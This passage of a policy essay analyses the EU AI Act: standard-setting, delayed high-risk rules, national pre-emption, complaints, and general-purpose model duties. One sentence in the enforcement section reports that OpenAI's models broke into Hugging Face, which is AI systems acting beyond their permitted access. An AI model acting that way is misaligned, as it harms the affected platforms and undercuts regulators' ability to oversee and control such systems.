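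Veale's 2022 article with the public policy scholar Kira Matus compares machine learning with commodities that carry sustainability labels, according to the summary in his *Publications*. Buyers of both care about things they can't observe in the finished product, such as whether a coffee grower paid fair wages or how the vendor of a scoring system collected its training data. Someone has to inspect the supply chain, and under the Act that is usually the vendor itself. Notified bodies would not fully solve this problem, since they depend on vendors' fees just as the GDPR's certifiers do.

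### The Commission's defence

The fullest official defence of the process is the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. In the reply, signed by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, the Commission argued that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". The Ombudsman had asked whether the standards bodies should adopt the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and so much of the expertise the work needs.

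The Commission also described its own control over the process. It requests the standards, and seven of its officials follow the committee as observers without a vote. In February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. It also refused to accept an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because it rested on a different idea of risk. ISO standards usually define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people. If a finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can decline to cite it in the Official Journal and can write "common specifications" itself. Parliament and national governments can also object.

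Much of this is persuasive. Legislators could not have written test procedures for every kind of high-risk system, and any written in 2021 would have predated ChatGPT. A committee can revise a standard without reopening the Act. The decision on ISO/IEC 42001 is also good evidence that the Commission does not simply approve whatever industry prefers.

The Commission's control is also the best answer to the argument that the delegation is unlawful under *Meroni*. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. It noted that a private body had written the standard, but stressed that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work. The Court has accepted that standards have legal effects without finding the delegation unlawful.

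But the Commission also told the Ombudsman that it "is not empowered to interfere" with a standard's technical content, as long as the drafters follow the right procedure and the text matches the law. That is a weaker kind of control, especially where a technical choice is also a choice about rights. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to see how a standard could specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable in hiring software without interpreting discrimination law. If it gives no figure, each vendor will choose its own.

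### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the committee as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. By the group's count, 54 of its 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The Commission responded by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts.

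Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, and the committee's member list omits employers. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them. Consultants are a particular problem because nobody has to disclose whose interests they represent. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by noting that the standards bodies' code of conduct includes transparency. Under the same code, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

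The 2021 paper was somewhat too pessimistic about participation, at least for organised groups. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and an association of small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The EU helps pay for this. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, though that has to cover all its standards work, not just AI. The Commission's own evaluation of the system still found that such organisations struggle with the cost, the length of the process and a lack of specialised skills. There is also no sign that job applicants or benefit claimants take part except through such groups.

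In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that had passed a public enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version instead. If a trade union finds a serious flaw at that stage, companies may therefore use the flawed version before the standards bodies fix it.

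On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided with the critics on openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission does not have to follow her advice. "AI and Global Governance", a 2023 review by Veale, Matus and Robert Gorwa, urged people who study arrangements like this to keep asking "Who benefits?" Vendors clearly do, since they get legal certainty at a modest price. Applicants benefit only if the standards are demanding, and they can't find out who argued for or against a particular clause.

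### Access to the finished text

The public can at least expect access to the standards once they take effect. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including the one for children's chemistry sets that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had used as an example. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and their sales of the texts. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law. It did not decide whether the texts could be under copyright.

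The judgment supports the 2021 paper's claim that standards function as law, but it doesn't make the drafting process public. In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The public can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but in February 2026 the German standards body DIN was charging at least €149.80 for a draft AI Act standard (DIN, 2026).

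### Late standards and a later law

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. Only one harmonised standard was in place by then, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose AI models, for which it relies on a code of practice.

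The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard sets out how to organise and document the work, but a vendor of hiring software still has no harmonised standard for whether its training data is representative enough or how accurate its scores must be. For that vendor, the standard changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says, "This standard changes everything."

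The delay weakens the argument that standards can keep up with the technology better than legislation can. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications as a fallback, and a missed deadline is one of the grounds for doing so. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was worried about the delay but had no plans to write any, though it might issue guidance.

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules through the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with the AI Act, which became law in July 2026. The rules for hiring software and other standalone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 rather than 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 rather than August 2027. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities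 and conformity assessment.

The sixteen-month suspension of the essential requirements is the best evidence for the claim that the standards are voluntary in law but not in practice. If companies could readily apply the requirements without standards, the missing standards would have been a poor reason for the suspension. The delay shows how much companies need the technical detail, as a defender of the system could point out. It also means that two private associations helped decide when an EU law would take effect, because they finished late.

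The postponement may last longer than sixteen months for some applicants. Software already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but providers of software meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that buys a scoring system next year could therefore keep using it without those rules applying, as long as the vendor does not significantly change its design.

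## National law, enforcement and general-purpose models under the AI Act

A national parliament might want to close this gap with its own law on hiring software, or on the many systems that the AI Act doesn't list as high-risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that EU law might not allow this, and that the Act could deregulate AI more than it regulates it.

### Could the Act block national rules?

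Some EU laws set a minimum, and member states can add stricter rules. Others use maximum harmonisation, which prevents stricter national rules in the field the law covers, so that companies can sell a compliant product throughout the EU. National courts must then set aside any national rule that conflicts with the EU law.

The draft AI Act laid down harmonised rules for the sale and use of AI systems. It defined AI to include statistical and logic-based software, so most programs had some feature that fell within the definition. Yet nearly all its duties applied to high-risk systems. Product safety laws do not usually harmonise matters on which they impose no requirements. If the Act did, a system outside the high-risk list would face almost no EU rules, and member states could not add their own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this a "cliff edge".

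They were more certain about how the Act would limit national rules on the sale of AI systems than about how it would limit rules on their use. A country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market would need the Commission's approval under a narrow exception in the EU treaties. There were few precedents for rules on use, because earlier laws of this type had put no duties on users after installation. The French law of 2016 on public bodies' algorithms, for example, applies whether or not an algorithm is high-risk, so French courts might have had to stop applying it to those that are not.

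*Philip Morris* (2016) offered a possible solution. Tobacco companies had challenged a directive that let member states go beyond EU packaging rules, for example by requiring plain packs. They argued that its legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, did not permit minimum harmonisation. The Court of Justice upheld the directive, holding that it fully harmonised some aspects of packaging and left the rest to member states. The AI Act also rests mainly on Article 114, so a court could try the same approach. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted this would work. The text of the tobacco directive limited it to "certain aspects" of packaging, referred repeatedly to aspects it did not regulate, and expressly let states go further in places. The draft AI Act had only one comparable clause, which preserved other duties on the users of high-risk systems. It also had a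 recital against national restrictions on the use of AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

There is also a respectable argument that the draft only partly harmonised the rules on using AI. It listed "harmonised transparency rules" as a separate item, which would have been unnecessary if it had already harmonised everything about the use of AI. This reading also fits the usual practice in product safety law, and a recital cannot create a prohibition of its own. But even under partial harmonisation, a company can challenge a national restriction that seriously impedes trade, and the government must then show that the restriction is proportionate.

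The final Act settles only part of this. Article 1 still covers the use of AI systems in general, and the adopted text published by the Council of the EU keeps the recital. But legislators added exceptions. Under Article 2(11), which appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states may have rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. This may not help the 800 rejected applicants in the earlier example, because they never became the employer's workers. States may also restrict facial recognition and other remote biometric identification more tightly than the Act does.

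The French rules now look fairly safe. Under Article 50(6), the Act's own transparency duties do not affect those that national law places on deployers. The definition of AI is also narrower, because a system must infer how to produce its outputs. This excludes software that only applies rules people wrote, such as a fixed formula for calculating a benefit.

Other national laws are more open to challenge. Italy's 2025 law on AI requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients about the AI they use, and lets them use it only for supporting tasks. The first rule resembles the French one, but the second restricts many systems that are not high-risk, and nothing in the Act clearly authorises it. Italian courts may have to set the second rule aside if the Act harmonises the whole field, whereas Italy would only have to justify it if the Act harmonises some matters and not others. The exception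 for workers is some evidence that the Act harmonises the whole field, since legislators would hardly have needed it if states were already free to act. However, legislators sometimes add such clauses for reassurance.

### The ban on manipulation

The draft banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques, or exploited weaknesses due to age or disability, to distort people's behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to the requirement of physical or psychological harm, because manipulation often causes harm gradually. An app that learns how to keep a lonely teenager scrolling all night may never cause a single event that a court would call harm. They contrasted this requirement with domestic abuse law, which increasingly considers patterns of control as well as separate assaults.

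The draft also required intent, which few vendors would admit to. Companies already sold stalking software, for example, as a way for parents to keep track of their children. Consumer law already banned many commercial practices that distort people's economic decisions, without such a harm test.

The final ban is wider in most respects. It covers deceptive techniques and protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. It can apply to a system that distorts behaviour even if that was not its objective. According to a recital, harm can be financial and can accumulate over time, which addresses the objection about gradual damage. But the harm must now be "significant", so an authority would still have to show that the app had seriously hurt the teenager or was reasonably likely to.

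In July 2026, legislators added two bans without the harm test. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider can break the law unintentionally if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable precautions. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommended a test based on what a reasonable person would accept, as in Canadian privacy law. The new bans come close to that, though for a much narrower problem, and make it harder for a vendor to argue that it only sold a general tool.

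### The right to complain

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. Under the draft, they would have learned about problems mainly from companies. Deployers had to report faults to providers, who had to report them to the authority. The draft gave neither people harmed by a system nor consumer groups a right to complain or sue. In her Jotwell review, Kaminski found the lack of individual rights "shocking" and wondered whether other EU laws made up for it.

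The authorities were used to inspecting products, but they would have to look for deepfakes on social networks and examine how governments used AI in welfare. The Commission expected this to take between 1 and 25 extra staff in each member state, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called "dangerously optimistic".

Under Article 85 of the final Act, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority. This includes those not affected themselves, such as a journalist or a charity. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as is appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if the authority fails to do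 so.

The legislators' justification is in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, which says that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people harmed by AI. That would answer Kaminski's question if the remedies worked well. The final Act also lets consumer groups bring collective court actions over breaches. Veale's work on online advertising gives some idea of what to expect, because people already had the GDPR's stronger right to complain about that industry.

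### What complaints achieved in online advertising

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi, Veale and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on 680 websites that used one of the five leading consent tools, drawn from the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK. To pass the study's undemanding test, a site had to obtain consent through a clear action, make refusing as easy as accepting, and have no boxes ticked in advance. Only 11.8% passed. In an experiment with 40 people, moving the "reject" button off the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, so websites had a good commercial reason to move it. The GDPR had by then applied for well over a year, and any visitor could have complained. In January 2025 the ICO was still raising concerns with 134 of the 200 most popular UK sites.

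Many of these pop-ups ask for consent to real-time bidding, in which companies bid for ad space while a page loads. The website sends many companies a description of the visitor, which may include her location, her device and what she is reading. The highest bidder shows her an advert, but the losing bidders also have the data, and the website has little control over what they do with it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in a 2022 article that the practice was structurally difficult to reconcile with data protection law, according to the summary in Veale's *Publications*.

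Veale had complained about it in September 2018 with Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group. The ICO's 2019 review found widespread problems, but the ICO paused its investigation during the pandemic and closed the complaint later in 2020 without taking enforcement action. Killock and Veale took the case to a tribunal, which held in November 2021 that they could challenge how the ICO had handled the complaint but not the conclusion it had reached.

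He also complained about Twitter, which sends links through its own shortening service and can record who clicks on them. Veale had asked for data on his own clicks, and Twitter had refused, saying that finding it would take disproportionate effort. The Irish data protection authority opened an inquiry in October 2018 and still listed it as open in its annual report for 2019.

Other people's complaints got further in Belgium, where they concerned IAB Europe, an advertising industry association whose framework records a visitor's choices in a pop-up and passes them to the bidders. In February 2022 the Belgian authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and held it jointly responsible for the processing, although it had argued that it only set a standard. The decision cited Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's article extensively. Veale, Nouwens and Cristiana Santos wrote that year that the authorities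 now had a "blueprint" for dealing with an industry that was hard to regulate. They also thought that IAB Europe could not make real-time bidding lawful by changing its framework unless the bidding itself changed fundamentally.

The courts accepted part of this. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that IAB Europe could be a joint controller of the recorded choices, but not automatically of what the bidders did afterwards. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but upheld the fine. The blueprint therefore works for the consent records but not for the auctions, which were the main problem.

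The Belgian case would probably not have happened without complaints, which supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius' view that the AI Act needed a right to complain. But even under the GDPR's stronger right, complaints took years to lead to one modest fine, and real-time bidding continued. Killock and Veale could take the ICO to a tribunal, but Article 85 of the AI Act provides no similar remedy, so anyone whose complaint an authority ignores will have to rely on national law.

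### Who will enforce the Act?

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is more than the Commission estimated in 2021 that any country would need to add, though the figures are not directly comparable because the estimate did not include supervising general-purpose models.

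The July 2026 amendments also move some cases from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), if a national authority asks the Office to act on such a system, the Office should reply within four months saying whether it will. Members of the public can report these systems through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply.

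### From GPT-3 to general-purpose models

The AI Office's work on models addresses a problem that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had illustrated with GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. The draft Act made providers responsible for disclosing that their chatbots were machines. If someone used GPT-3 to write Twitter posts, it was hard to say who the provider was. OpenAI supplied only a general model, which could write fake legislation as easily as a news article, so requiring every output to end with "#bot" would be odd. But if the customer was the provider, someone who had typed a few instructions could have a manufacturer's legal duties. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested dropping the distinction between provider and user.

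Legislators kept it and added separate duties for the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and form part of many other systems. The provider must document the model for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* sets out. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Legislators also adopted a version of the "#bot" idea by requiring providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a way that software can detect.

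If an employer tells a general chatbot to score job applications, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess and document it. The chatbot's original provider must help, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that users of adaptable AI services might acquire these duties without the expertise to carry them out.

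A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is large enough, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains. In its July 2025 guidance, the Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behaviour considerably but usually takes far less computing power than that.

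Veale and João Pedro Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, identify fine-tuning as one of several possible loopholes, along with the treatment of open-source and non-commercial models. They also found "significant omissions and misstatements" in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply. Some of these could put a company that relies on the code at risk of breaking the law. Companies face this risk because the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. Their chapter does not cover the rules on systemic risk, so it does not assess the code's safety provisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the code's signatories, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

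Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

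This is faster than most enforcement of the GDPR, but the Commission still depends on companies for information. After OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, Gao reported. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build on a model, so a writer who thinks a developer ignored her copyright cannot use it.

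### Supply chains and model marketplaces

A rejected job applicant may have to deal with an employer, the vendor of its scoring system, the developer of the model inside that system, and the cloud company that runs it. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company in such a chain cannot see what the others are doing. The Act's documentation duties help each company understand its supplier's product, but they do not let the applicant see the whole chain.

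Some models come from sites where anyone can upload one. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai dealt with controversial uploads. Models are harder to moderate than photographs or videos because a model has many uses and may contain some of its training material. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, whose maker had trained it on posts from a notoriously racist forum. Civitai hosted many models that imitated real people's faces. Users could make harmless parodies or pornography with them, and the site could not see what people made once they had downloaded a model.

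The Act contains little about these sites. The new ban on intimate images covers supplying a system that makes them and using one for that purpose, but not purely personal, non-professional use. Supply is covered only if it occurs in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a model may not be covered. A site that merely hosts the model is probably neither its provider nor its deployer. Other EU rules require hosts to act when they learn of illegal content, and market surveillance authorities can order online intermediaries to stop offering a product. The authorities would first have to find the model among all the others on the site, and with so few staff they will probably rely on someone to report it.
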